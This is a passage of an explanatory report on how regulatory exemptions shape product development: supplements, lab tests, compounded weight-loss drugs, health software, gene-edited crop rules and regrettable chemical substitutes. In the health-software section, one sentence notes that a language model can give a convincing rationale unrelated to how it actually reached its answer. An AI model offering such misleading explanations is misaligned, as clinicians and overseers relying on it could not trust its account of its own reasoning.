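The test will be weak, though, because in July 2025 Congress removed the fines for missing the standards. Without a fine, truck status saves a maker little under CAFE, so makers might drop features they added to obtain it even if NHTSA had left the definition alone. High fuel prices could also change what people buy. NPR put petrol at close to $4.50 a gallon when the government announced the final rule. Makers may still design for stricter standards in case a later government restores them, or because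 they sell the same vehicles abroad. Sue Helper, an economist quoted by NPR, expects weaker American standards to slow progress on efficient and electric vehicles and leave American companies with less practice at building them.

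## Tracking exempt categories: supplements, laboratory tests and compounded drugs

There is often no official record of American health products that don't need premarket approval, because a company can usually start selling a new vitamin pill or fitness app without telling the FDA. The available counts show some exempt categories growing fast, but growth alone doesn't prove that companies moved research out of the regulated category.

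### Supplements since 1994

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 covers vitamins, minerals, herbs and similar ingredients that people swallow. FDA's *Information for Consumers on Using Dietary Supplements* explains that under this law the FDA cannot require approval before sale, and that in many cases a firm need not even notify the agency. A firm that uses an ingredient new to the American market generally has to send the FDA safety information 75 days before selling the product, but it doesn't have to wait for approval.

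The line between a supplement and a drug depends largely on what the seller claims. A company may claim on the label that a pill "supports joint health" if it adds that the FDA has not evaluated the statement. If the company claims that the pill treats arthritis, the same pill is legally an unapproved drug. A company can therefore often avoid a clinical trial by changing the claim on the label.

The National Academies' *Dietary Supplements* (2005) reports that about 600 manufacturers sold about 4,000 supplements in 1994, and it cites an FDA estimate of more than 29,000 products around 2000. Scripps News' *How are dietary supplements regulated?* gives a later FDA figure of more than 95,000. Going from 4,000 to 29,000 in six years would take more than 4,000 new products a year, but the National Academies put launches at about 1,000 a year. Part of the increase probably comes from a change in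 what people counted as a product.

The sales figures have a similar problem. The Natural Products Association, an industry group, says that yearly sales rose from $4 billion to $50 billion in the 25 years after the law, or about 11% a year. But the Institute of Medicine's *The Extraordinary Case of Dietary Supplements* lists sales of $10.4 billion for 1996. From that starting point, sales grew about 7% a year before adjusting for inflation.

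Much of this growth looks like a response to consumer demand. By the industry's count, the share of Americans who take supplements rose from 42% to about three-quarters. Vitamins, the last of which (B12) was isolated in 1948, made up 48% of sales in 1996. There has been some product development too. Cara Welch, who directs the FDA's supplement programmes, says in HBW Insight's *The Dietary Supplement Market US FDA Is Regulating Isn’t Your 1994 DSHEA* that supplements have become more complex as well as more numerous.

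Clinical research is scarcer, because the law doesn't require it and a firm can rarely patent a herb. If one company paid for a large trial, its competitors could advertise the result. The US government paid for some of the best-known trials, including those of ginkgo for dementia and glucosamine for arthritic knees, and neither supplement showed a clear benefit overall. The patent problem would remain if Congress repealed the exemption, so the exemption doesn't fully explain the scarcity of research.

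The 1994 law does give companies one direct reason to avoid trials. If a company starts substantial, publicly known trials of an ingredient as a drug before anyone has sold it as a supplement or food, nobody may sell it as a supplement afterwards. The FDA has applied this clause to cannabidiol (CBD), a compound from cannabis. A company that wants to be able to sell an ingredient as a supplement is therefore better off selling it before running trials, if it runs them at all.

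Some sellers put drugs into products they call supplements. From 2007 to 2016, the FDA identified 776 supplements with undeclared drug ingredients, most of them sold for sexual enhancement or weight loss. Some contained sildenafil, the active ingredient in Viagra. Their sellers were illegally relabelling a drug that a company had already researched under the approval system.

Companies sometimes seek approval even when an exempt category is available, though. Fish oil has been sold as a supplement for decades, yet the drug company Amarin ran a trial with more than 8,000 patients to get its purified version, Vascepa, approved for preventing heart attacks. Approval let Amarin make a claim that no supplement seller could, and charge a higher price because of it.

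### Tests that one laboratory makes and uses

A laboratory-developed test is a diagnostic test that a single clinical laboratory both makes and uses. The FDA held for decades that it could regulate these tests as medical devices, but it generally chose not to. The exemption depended on who ran the test, regardless of what it measured. A company that sold a cancer test to hospitals as a kit needed FDA review, but it did not if hospitals sent their samples to the company's own laboratory. Genomic Health used its own laboratory to run Oncotype DX, which estimates how likely a breast cancer is to return. The exemption may therefore have changed how companies delivered tests more than which tests they invented.

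In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have ended the exemption for laboratory-developed tests in five stages. Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, about a month before the first stage was due, according to the law firm McCarter & English. Papagiannopoulos's *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* analyses his ruling that the FDA had exceeded its authority. The FDA didn't appeal, and on 19 September it restored the old wording, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). Laboratories still answer to the federal Medicare agency, according to Hooper Lundy's *Texas Federal District Court Vacates Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests*. That agency's standards cover how well a laboratory runs its tests, but they don't require proof before launch that a result is useful for treating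 patients.

The evidence on the accuracy of laboratory-made tests is mixed. FDA officials reported in 2020 that 82 of the first 125 laboratory-made COVID-19 tests submitted for emergency authorisation had design or validation problems. Those laboratories were working in a hurry, however, and their ordinary tests may be better. The College of American Pathologists checks laboratories by sending them samples with known answers. In its checks for three common cancer genes, laboratory-made tests and FDA-approved kits both gave acceptable results more than 97% of the time. That is reassuring about tests for well-understood genes, but such checks reveal little about a proprietary test that only one laboratory offers, because there is no second laboratory to compare it with.

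Both sides also claimed to be protecting innovation. AABB, an association for blood banks and transfusion medicine, had joined a coalition which warned that the rule could stifle innovation. Medical Device Network reports that the laboratories that sued called the device rules "inappropriate and ill-suited" to their work. The FDA argued that the exemption discouraged kit makers from investing in evidence, because a laboratory could offer a rival test without any. It is plausible that the exemption redirected innovation in this way, but the rule's first stage never began, so nobody can compare research before and after it.

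Some companies have sought approval they could have avoided. Foundation Medicine was already selling a tumour-gene test from its own laboratory when the FDA approved a version of it in 2017. Medicare proposed to pay for the approved test the same day. For that company, access to a large buyer apparently justified the cost of seeking approval.

### Copies of weight-loss drugs

Compounding means preparing a medicine for a particular patient, for example without an ingredient that the patient can't tolerate. The FDA doesn't review compounded drugs before sale. The law allows compounding by two routes, each named after a section of the drug statute, and the FDA (2026) sets out the conditions.

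| | 503A | 503B |
|---|---|---|
| Who compounds | State-licensed pharmacies and physicians | Outsourcing facilities, which can work in bulk |
| Prescription for a named patient | Required | Not required |
| Copies of drugs on the market | Not "regularly or in inordinate amounts" | Prohibited unless the drug is in shortage |
| Use of raw active ingredients | Limited to certain ingredients | Only if on an FDA list of clinical needs, or if the drug is in shortage |

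A drug shortage opens a temporary exemption for compounders. The FDA listed semaglutide (Ozempic and Wegovy) as in shortage in 2022 and added tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound) that December, according to Orrick's *FDA Moves to Shut the Door on Large-Scale Compounding of GLP-1 Drugs* (2026). Both are GLP-1 drugs, which reduce appetite. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Moves to Permanently Close the Door on Compounded GLP-1s* (2026) reports that compounders sold copies for about $150 to $300 a month when the branded drugs cost more than $1,000. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in late 2024 and the semaglutide shortage in February 2025, and the last grace period ended that May.

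People still take compounded copies of GLP-1 drugs. Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026) found that 11% of 5,065 adults surveyed in May and June 2026 were taking a GLP-1 drug for weight loss, up from 3% in 2024. Of those users, 18% took a compounded version, which works out to about 2% of adults, or roughly 5 million people. Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, has estimated only 1 million, according to BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s*. The two figures may cover different periods, and 13% of the users in Gallup's survey weren't sure whether their drug was brand-name.

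Gallup's figures show roughly equal switching in both directions, with about 6.5% of all users having switched from a brand to a compounded drug and 7.3% from a compounded drug to a brand. Gallup concludes that users are moving toward compounded drugs, because 36% of compounded users had switched from a brand and only 11% of brand users had switched from a compounded drug, but this comparison ignores that there are many more brand users. The compounded share may even have fallen. Quartz (2026) cites a survey from two years earlier that put it close to a third, although the two surveys may not be comparable.

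Very little of this growth came from new research. Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly had discovered the drugs and run the trials, and compounders sold versions to patients who couldn't get the brands because of short supply or high prices. Among people who switched from a brand to a compounded version, 53% gave cost or insurance coverage as their main reason.

According to the National Law Review, many compounders tried to make their products look different from the approved ones after the shortages ended. Under the FDA's guidance, a compounded drug is essentially a copy if it has the same active ingredient, a similar strength and the same route into the body, unless the prescriber documents a significant difference for that patient. The FDA may still call a mixture of semaglutide and vitamin B12 a copy if both ingredients are within 10% of the strengths already on the market and patients take the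 mixture the same way as the two marketed drugs. The agency also tolerates four or fewer prescriptions of a copy per calendar month. Compounders can therefore try to fall just outside the 10% range or stay within the prescription limit, though a dose 11% stronger might still count as "easily substitutable".

A change of dose or an added vitamin is mostly relabelling, but a new form of the drug is harder to classify. In February 2026 the telehealth company Hims & Hers launched a compounded semaglutide pill, which it attributed to eight years of investment in its pharmacies and distribution. That investment was real, but it went mainly into making and delivering drugs rather than finding out whether they work. Fortune (2026) reports that the FDA announced an investigation and that the company dropped the pill two days after launching it.

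Enforcement has been slow to change behaviour. In September 2025 the FDA published more than 55 warning letters to online sellers, but most of the industry kept advertising and compounding, according to Spencer Fane's *FDA and Novo Nordisk Warn of GLP-1 Telehealth Compounding Take Down* (2026). In spring 2026 the FDA proposed keeping semaglutide, tirzepatide and liraglutide, an older related drug, off the list of ingredients that outsourcing facilities may use. A federal appeals court then upheld the FDA's decisions to declare both shortages over. Clark Hill's *Fifth Circuit Upholds FDA GLP-1 Shortage Decisions, Narrowing Path for Mass-Market Compounding* (2026) explains that pharmacies can still compound for an individual with a documented need, but can no longer use the shortages to justify routine large-scale copying. In November, Hims & Hers agreed to offer its patients Lilly's approved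 drugs at Lilly's prices, according to Gerlach's *Lilly–Hims & Hers GLP-1 Deal Tests Whether Convenience Can Deliver Continuity* (2026).

### Unapproved peptides

While the FDA was restricting copies of approved drugs, the government loosened the rules for substances that nobody has taken through approval. HHS, which oversees the FDA, announced in *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) that it would not act against pharmacies and physicians that compound certain peptides (short chains of amino acids). The policy covers six, including BPC-157 and TB-500, and the government gave no end date, according to NCPA's *FDA grants enforcement discretion to compounding six peptides* (2026). FDA staff had worried about the limited evidence, as Niasse reports, but an advisory panel backed all six.

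Three weeks later, Hims & Hers launched a line of five compounded products, including the peptide sermorelin and vitamin B12. None of the five was among the six peptides in the new policy, but *Hims & Hers pushes beyond weight loss with Peptides+* (2026) notes that the company plans to add BPC-157 and TB-500. More than 10,000 people had joined its early-access list in 15 days. Three weeks is far too short for new research, and most studies of BPC-157 and TB-500 have been in animals.

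The policy could still discourage later research. A company that took BPC-157 through trials would have to recover the cost while competing with pharmacies that sold the same substance without having paid for trials. But these peptides were popular for years without anyone running the trials needed for approval, so there may be little regulated research to lose.

### Health software and its wording

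Health software can escape the device rules in two main ways. It can be a "general wellness" product, which encourages a healthy lifestyle and carries little risk, or it can support a clinician's decisions without replacing them. On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on both. *FDA Updates Broaden Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software Devices Under Enforcement* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes three resulting groups: regulated devices, devices whose regulation the FDA chooses not to enforce, and products that aren't devices.

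The wellness exemption now includes some products that use non-invasive sensors to estimate bodily measurements, according to Jones Day (2026). In July 2025, the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, a maker of wearable trackers, about a feature that estimates blood pressure. Whoop called it a wellness feature, but the FDA replied that blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing disease. The new guidance is closer to Whoop's position. If the number of wellness products that estimate blood pressure now rises, some of the increase will come from the wider exemption.

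JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that references to disease or urgent decisions can still bring even low-risk software under FDA oversight. Makers of AI products word their descriptions accordingly. The day after the FDA issued the guidance, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records to its chatbot. The company said the product was meant to support medical care, not replace it, and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI must have designed it before the new guidance came out, so the guidance can't have caused the design, but the older version of the guidance drew much the same distinction.

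The exemption for decision-support software depends partly on whether a clinician can check the reasons for a recommendation. According to Faegre Drinker, the FDA is more likely to call software a device the more it is a "black box". This could usefully redirect research toward models whose reasoning doctors can inspect. It could also lead companies to attach a written explanation to an unchanged model. A language model can produce a convincing rationale for almost any answer, whether or not the rationale reflects how it reached that answer.

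It is unclear how directly the guidance addresses AI. FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented it as a way to promote AI innovation, but neither document specifically mentions AI, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). The law firm Foley & Lardner still reads the documents as addressing AI chatbots. The guidance is also non-binding, so a company that builds a product around it risks the FDA changing its position.

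### Looking for a matching fall

No published study seems to have tested whether regulated research fell as any of these categories grew. The closest is Rogers's, which looked for research diverted from neighbouring types of medical device and found no clear sign of it. But a supplement company can switch ingredients much more easily than a specialised device inventor can change fields.

The supplement law would be hard to study in the same way because it applied nationwide from one date and covered thousands of ingredients at once, which leaves no obvious control group inside the United States. Other countries regulate supplements differently, but drug companies develop products for all of them together.

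The weight-loss drugs offer a better test, because the exemption began and ended on known dates for particular drugs. If the copies discouraged research, Novo Nordisk and Lilly should have started fewer trials of semaglutide and tirzepatide, relative to drugs that compounders couldn't copy. The effect might be small, because compounded users are 18% of the market and many of them would not have paid for a brand. Research has not obviously collapsed so far, since both companies have brought weight-loss pills to market. But they began developing those pills before the copies became common, and the surge in demand that caused the shortages and let compounders in also made further research attractive.

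The regulated category has also grown in health AI. The FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices had passed 1,000 entries before the 2026 guidance. The list might be longer without the wellness and decision-support exemptions, but nobody keeps a comparable list of exempt products.

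## Comparing countries: mutagenesis and gene editing in crop breeding

Crop developers in the United States often write to the government to confirm that a new plant is exempt, which leaves a record that most exempt health products lack. Countries also set different regulatory thresholds for crops, so the same plant can be exempt in one country and need approval in another.

### Three ways to change a plant's DNA

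In transgenesis, breeders give a crop a new trait by inserting a gene from an unrelated species. They usually deliver the gene with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that naturally inserts its own DNA into plants, or use a "gene gun" to shoot it into cells on tiny metal particles.

Mutagenesis changes a plant's existing DNA. Since the early twentieth century, breeders have treated seeds with radiation or chemicals that damage DNA at random, then grown thousands of plants and kept the few with a useful mutation. The plants they keep also carry many other mutations that the breeders did not select for.

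Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen site. In CRISPR, the best-known method, an enzyme cuts the DNA there, and the cell loses or gains a few nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) as it repairs the cut. Researchers can also supply a template for the cell to copy.

Random mutagenesis and gene editing can produce the same plant. For example, either method can make a single-nucleotide change that lets a crop survive a whole family of weedkillers. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) acknowledges that no laboratory test can show which method produced a given DNA sequence. A law that treats the two methods differently therefore regulates plants by how they were made, and officials have to rely largely on the breeder's account of that.

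### Europe's exemption for older methods

EU law has required approval for genetically modified organisms (GMOs) since 1990, but it exempts plants made by mutagenesis. The current directive, from 2001, predates CRISPR gene editing. In July 2018, in a case brought by the French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and others, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption does not cover mutagenesis techniques that appeared or were mostly developed after the directive. An edited plant with one planned mutation therefore needed full GMO approval, even though a plant with many random mutations needed none. In 2023 the court held that applying random mutagenesis to cells grown in a dish does not by itself remove the exemption.

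The 2026 regulation divides edited plants into two categories. A category 1 plant is exempt from the GMO rules once officials have verified that it qualifies, which takes about 11 weeks if nobody objects. Each insertion or substitution can be at most 20 nucleotides long, but deletions can be any length. A plant can have up to three such changes in each protein-coding sequence and up to 20 in total per copy of its genome, so a potato, which has four copies, could have up to 80. Under certain conditions, breeders can also insert longer stretches of DNA from plants the crop can be crossed with. Other edited plants are category 2 and still need approval, as does any edited plant designed to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, however small the edit.

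According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old GMO rules.

### The American line and the ruling of 2024

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulates engineered plants as possible plant pests. Its rules, which date from 1987, cover a plant if the developer used DNA from a plant pest or used a pest to deliver the DNA, or if officials have another reason to suspect a pest risk. The rules covered most early transgenic crops because developers made them using *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes tumours in plants. To grow such a crop freely, its developer has to petition USDA with extensive data, including field trial results.

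In May 2020, USDA switched to exemptions based on the kind of genetic change. *Global regulatory trends of genome editing technology in agriculture and food* lists the exempt changes as a cut that the cell had repaired without a template, a swap of a single base pair, and a gene or variant already known in the crop's gene pool. A federal court in California struck down the rule on 2 December 2024. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*, the court faulted USDA for not analysing conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption for changes that conventional breeding could achieve. The court left in place the exemptions that at least 99 plants had already received.

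After a court vacated USDA's 2020 biotechnology rules, the department went back to its older ones. *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, from APHIS, the USDA agency in charge, reports that exemption inquiries resumed in January 2025 and petitions in March. Most edited crops still do not need approval, because a plant without pest DNA usually falls outside the older rules too. The ruling even helped some developers. George, Hornstein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lessons for a SECURE Future* that the 2020 rule required a review for plants with several edits and for new transgenic plants made without pest DNA. Many of these can avoid review under the older rules.

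USDA now plans a narrower change. In slides presented in February 2026, APHIS proposed that once a product is cleared, later versions of it would not need a new petition. Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 8 June. In a Federal Register notice (2026), USDA had also asked the public whether it should keep distinguishing engineered organisms from conventional ones.

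Argentina and Japan chose lighter rules for edited crops earlier. Since 2015, Argentine officials have decided case by case whether a plant contains a new combination of genetic material. A plant without one does not count as a GMO. Developers can request a decision while a plant is still a design, so they learn its legal status before paying for the research. In Japan, developers give the government information about an edited plant before selling it, but they generally don't need approval if no outside DNA remains. Japan does regulate edits made with a template, as the 2020 American rule generally did.

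| Method | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 | United States since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation or chemicals | Exempt | Exempt | Not covered |
| Small edit, no foreign DNA | GMO approval | Exempt once verified, except for herbicide tolerance and insecticides | Usually not covered |
| Gene from an unrelated species | GMO approval | GMO approval | Petition if a plant pest was involved |

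### Choosing a method to fit the rule

The best evidence that developers adapted their methods to the rules predates CRISPR. According to George and colleagues, some developers began using methods in the late 2000s that left no plant pest DNA in the finished crop. They wrote to USDA asking whether such plants were regulated, and USDA created a process called "Am I Regulated?" to answer them. For example, the lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro used a gene gun and DNA from other plants to make a bluegrass that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. In 2011 USDA concluded that the grass was not covered by its rules. An earlier Scotts grass with the same trait contained plant pest DNA and stayed under regulation for more than a decade. Scotts changed its method but kept working on the same trait, so it redesigned a product rather than moving to a different kind of research.

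Potato researchers have made a similar adaptation. Researchers often use *Agrobacterium* to insert the editing tool's DNA into a plant, then cross the edited plant and select offspring without that DNA. This is difficult or impossible in potatoes, which farmers grow from tubers. *Genome Editing for Crop Improvement* describes an alternative in which researchers put the tool into single cells temporarily and regrow whole plants from those cells. The resulting plants contain no foreign DNA and are exempt in the United States. Researchers have reason to develop this technique both because of the exemption and because many buyers object to foreign DNA.

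The EU's GMO exemption for crops bred by random mutagenesis may explain why companies kept using the method after better ones became available, but it can't explain why research on herbicide-tolerant versions began. The chemical company BASF sells wheat, rice and oilseed rape under the Clearfield name that survive one of its herbicides. Breeders made several of these crops with chemical mutagens, and farmers in many countries can grow them without GMO approval. Research on them began in the 1980s, before the EU had a GMO law.

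The new EU regulation will strengthen that incentive. It excludes herbicide-tolerant plants from category 1 because growing them carelessly can breed resistant weeds. According to the regulation, this risk exists "regardless of the breeding technique", but random mutagenesis remains exempt even for this trait. From 2028, a company that wants to sell a herbicide-tolerant crop in Europe will therefore have a reason to use chemical mutagenesis instead of CRISPR. In the United States, by contrast, gene editing is treated more leniently than transgenesis. The Breakthrough Institute's *Some Biotechnology Product Reviews Have Gotten Faster, Despite Changing Regulations* reports that USDA quickly clears many edited herbicide-tolerant crops but scrutinises transgenic ones.

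The 2018 ruling offers another test because it suddenly confirmed a heavier burden on edited crops in one large market, but its effect is hard to measure. Euroseeds, the European seed industry's association, surveyed breeding companies afterwards, and many said they had stopped or cut back work on the new techniques, though they had an interest in saying so while they were lobbying for lighter rules. Patent counts are hard to interpret because the United States and China already led Europe in patents on CRISPR-edited plants before the ruling. Field trials are also a poor guide because they need permission under the GMO rules. A drop in European trials could mean that companies had abandoned the research, moved the trials abroad or kept the plants in greenhouses.

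### Cheaper tools or lighter rules

Gene editing would probably have spread under any rule, because it is cheaper and more precise than older methods. Hartman et al. link the arrival of small and medium-sized developers to the tools' lower cost, which also makes it practical to work on crops other than staples such as corn and wheat.

Industry estimates suggest that regulation accounts for a significant share, but less than half, of the cost of bringing a new crop trait to market. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster reviews, cites data from the four largest crop biotechnology companies showing that developing a trait and getting it authorised in several countries cost an average of $115 million between 2017 and 2022. Regulatory science accounted for 29% of that and registration for another 9%, or about $44 million together. The other $71 million would remain even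 if every country exempted the plant. These are large companies' costs for crops sold around the world, so a university releasing a blackberry in one country would spend much less.

Delay adds to the cost. USDA completed 30 reviews of petitions between 2015 and 2025. It finished none within the 180 days its regulations allow, and only eight within 360 days.

Two findings are hard to explain by cheaper editing alone. First, the earliest inquiries reached USDA by 2010, two years before scientists described CRISPR as an editing tool, so the wish to avoid the petition process must have come from something else. Second, after the 2020 rule replaced petitions with a simpler review that was about twice as fast, big companies submitted far fewer of the transgenic crops than they had under the petition process. Editing can't account for this difference, because all these crops were transgenic. The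 simpler review probably brought in smaller developers, although it ran for only a few years, and transgenic methods had also become cheaper and more familiar by then.

### Small developers and unusual crops

George and colleagues read 301 submissions to USDA to see who filed petitions and who sent "Am I Regulated?" inquiries. Companies with at least 250 employees filed 107 of the 131 petitions but only 29 of the 170 inquiries. Smaller companies sent 86 inquiries and universities sent 46. The inquiries came from 66 developers over about a decade, while the petitions came from 38 developers over nearly three decades.

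The crops differed too. More than half of all petitions came from large companies and were for commodity crops such as grains and oilseeds, and most petitioned traits were insect resistance or herbicide tolerance. Inquiries covered a wider range, including five plants that glow. Breakthrough Institute's *Can Regulators Keep Up With Biotech Innovation?* lists blackberry, pennycress and citrus among the plants that USDA confirmed as exempt under the 2020 rule. It also cites a study that found a similar widening in the first four years of Argentina's policy.

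However, an inquiry is a letter, while a petition requires years of data on a crop that a company expects to sell. A university can inquire about a plant that never leaves the greenhouse, so more new kinds of crop appear in inquiries than reach farmers. Developers could also keep details of their inquiries confidential, but not details of their petitions. George and colleagues conclude that diversity has not followed a single path set by changes in regulation. They expected the 2020 rule to be more restrictive in some respects than its supporters claimed.

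Most inquiries came from small firms and universities, which had rarely filed petitions. If companies had mainly moved projects out of the regulated category, the firms that filed most of the petitions should have filed most of the inquiries too. Much of the work by small firms and universities was therefore probably new to crop biotechnology, as Rogers found for medical devices that the FDA moved to a lower class. Some of it may still have replaced conventional breeding by the same people, which neither set of records covers.

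### What differs between countries besides the rules

A country's light rules and its many edited crops may have the same cause. Argentina depends heavily on farm exports and had grown transgenic soybeans for almost 20 years before it adopted its policy on editing, so its breeders might have taken up editing quickly under stricter rules too. Seed markets also differ between countries, and a company earns less from a new trait where farmers can replant saved grain than where they buy hybrid seed every year.

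Buyers can stop a crop even where regulators would allow it. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a glyphosate-tolerant wheat after North American farmers worried that foreign customers would refuse it, while Clearfield wheat, which tolerates a different herbicide, went on sale without that trouble. Breeders who avoided transgenic wheat may therefore have been responding more to millers and shoppers than to regulators. Strict rules can also change attitudes by making people think a product is dangerous. *Recent developments, challenges and opportunities in genome editing for crop science* describes a survey of more than 1,200 people in the United States and Switzerland, whose rules on edited crops differ widely. Respondents in both countries expressed positive feelings about edited potatoes, wheat and soybeans, and about a quarter of all respondents expressed negative ones, though their answers may not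 match what they buy.

Research can also move between the countries being compared. *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), by the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), reports that some companies are moving research to Argentina and Brazil. A comparison of American and Argentine research would double-count any projects that moved from the US to Argentina.

After July 2028, researchers can test the effects of Europe's new limits within a single market by checking whether insertions cluster at or just below 20 nucleotides and whether breeders return to random mutagenesis for herbicide tolerance. The regulation requires the Commission to monitor the effects of excluding herbicide-tolerant and insecticidal plants from category 1. Most CRISPR edits made without a template are only a few nucleotides long, so a large number of short insertions would be weak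 evidence that the limit influenced breeders unless edited plants in countries without the limit had noticeably longer insertions.

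## Case histories: replacing a restricted chemical with a less-studied one

The crop studies show that developers choose methods to suit a rule, but they contain little evidence on whether the public ended up safer. There is more evidence on chemicals, because laboratories can measure both a restricted chemical and its replacement in people's blood and urine.

A regrettable substitution is the replacement of a hazardous chemical with one that proves as harmful, or whose harms nobody has properly studied. The term dates from 2011, according to *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*. The replacement is often a close chemical relative, because similar molecules tend to do the same job and a company can usually switch without new equipment or new product tests. But similar molecules also tend to have similar effects on the body.

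### Why the rules leave room for relatives

Many restrictions name a single substance, so they don't cover even close copies of it. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, a company doesn't have to register a chemical if it makes or imports less than a tonne a year, and above that the required safety data increase with the tonnage. A chemical sold at 1 to 10 tonnes a year may have no data on long-term toxicity or on harm to a developing foetus (Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026, *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks*).

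The most extensive data requirements apply above 1,000 tonnes. If a company replaces 2,000 tonnes of one chemical with 500 tonnes each of four substitutes, it sells the same total, but none of the four is subject to those requirements. *Modernizing persistence–bioaccumulation–toxicity (PBT) assessment with high throughput animal-free methods* warns that substitutes can reach the market with too little assessment when many low-volume chemicals replace a single one.

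### Bisphenol A and its substitutes

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) in hard plastics, can linings and heat-sensitive (thermal) receipt paper, where it makes the text appear. BPA mimics the hormone oestrogen. The EU banned it from baby bottles in June 2011, and in 2018 lowered the limit on how much may pass into food from packaging, from 0.6 to 0.05 milligrams per kilogram. Since 2020, thermal paper sold in the EU may contain no more than 0.02% BPA. *Time Patterns in Internal Human Exposure Data to Bisphenols, Phthalates, DINCH* reports that many companies replaced BPA in thermal paper with bisphenol S (BPS).

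Chemists had known how to make BPS since the nineteenth century, so adopting it took little new research, but its safety was much less clear. In 2014, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared BPA with 19 other chemicals that could develop thermal paper, including BPS, and found none that was clearly safer. Nobody had tested the substitutes for many of the hazards, so the agency estimated those from computer models or data on similar chemicals. The EPA's findings were already available to paper makers who switched to BPS shortly before the 2020 limit.

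Later evidence on the substitutes was mostly unfavourable. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* cites a review of 32 studies that compared how strongly the chemicals mimic oestrogen. On average, bisphenol F (BPF), another common substitute, was 1.07 times as potent as BPA, and BPS was 0.32 times as potent. On this measure alone, replacing BPA with the same amount of BPS would reduce the hormonal effect by about two-thirds, but the paper concludes that neither substitute is a safer alternative. Other findings are stronger evidence against BPS. In tests on receptors in the cell membrane, it was at least as potent as the body's own oestrogen, and in January 2023 the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) listed it as a substance of very high concern because it can harm reproduction and disrupt hormones.

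The table shows how many people had each chemical in their urine. The American figures are those cited in the Canadian paper. The others come from *Exposure to Bisphenol A and Its Analogs among Thai School-Age Children* and *Disentangling the Multifactorial Influences on Diabetes Risk Among Rural Communities*, a 2026 study.

| People tested | BPA | BPS | BPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, 2013–2014 | 96% | 89% | 67% |
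| Thai children, 2019–2020 | 80% | 17% | 31% |
| Rural population, 2026 study | 49% | 100% | 24% |

The percentages depend partly on how sensitive each laboratory's equipment was, so small differences between rows mean little. The concentrations are more informative. The typical Thai child had about 100 times as much BPA as BPS, so the switch had barely begun there. In the rural study, BPS reached higher levels than BPA.

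In 2013 and 2014, US federal rules barred BPA from little more than baby bottles, children's cups and infant formula packaging, yet most Americans already had BPS in their urine. Companies were responding to worried customers as well as to regulators, so some of the European switch would probably have happened without the EU limits.

The EU now treats bisphenols partly as a group. A regulation adopted in December 2024 bans BPA and other bisphenols that EU law classifies as hazardous from materials that touch food, unless the EU authorises a particular use. Most products have until July 2026 to comply, and some have until January 2028. The EU limit for thermal paper still covers only BPA, although Switzerland has restricted both BPA and BPS in receipts since 2020. Germany proposed a general EU limit of 0.001% for BPA and other bisphenols that disrupt hormones in wildlife, but withdrew the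 proposal in 2023 to revise it.

### From PFOA to GenX

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) repel water and grease and barely break down in nature, which is why people call them "forever chemicals". The two best known, PFOS and PFOA, have chains of eight carbon atoms and stay in the human body for years. The chemical company 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS, and the EU restricted it in 2006. That year, the EPA persuaded eight companies to work toward eliminating PFOA by 2015.

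DuPont replaced PFOA, which it had used to manufacture Teflon, with GenX, a PFAS with six carbon atoms. The EPA allowed DuPont to produce GenX commercially in 2009. Developing GenX and a process that used it took real research, so this case is closer to redirection than the switch to BPS was.

GenX had one apparent advantage, because laboratory animals eliminated it much faster than people eliminate PFOA. But in its 2009 order, the EPA warned that GenX would persist in the environment and could be toxic, required more tests, and told DuPont to capture 99% of its emissions. In a two-year study that DuPont submitted in 2013, rats given high doses developed tumours of the liver and pancreas. In 2016, researchers reported GenX downstream of the factory in North Carolina's Cape Fear River, which supplies Wilmington's drinking water. Not all of that pollution came from the substitution. Chemours,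 which had taken over the factory, said another process there had been releasing GenX as a by-product since 1980.

Between 1999–2000 and 2017–2018, average levels of the older chemicals in Americans' blood fell by more than 85% for PFOS and more than 70% for PFOA. Researchers tested 344 Wilmington residents in 2017 and 2018, after Chemours had reduced its discharges, and found GenX in none of them. However, GenX leaves the blood within days, so blood tests can easily miss it.

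It is hard to say whether GenX is safer than PFOA. In 2021 the EPA set a safe daily dose for GenX of 3 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, below the 20 it had set for PFOA in 2016. On those figures, GenX looked almost seven times as toxic as PFOA. Then in 2024 the EPA lowered its safe dose for PFOA to 0.03 nanograms, which made PFOA look a hundred times as toxic as GenX. The new PFOA figure came from studies of people, while the GenX figure came from studies of mice. If researchers studied GenX in people as thoroughly, its safe dose might fall too.

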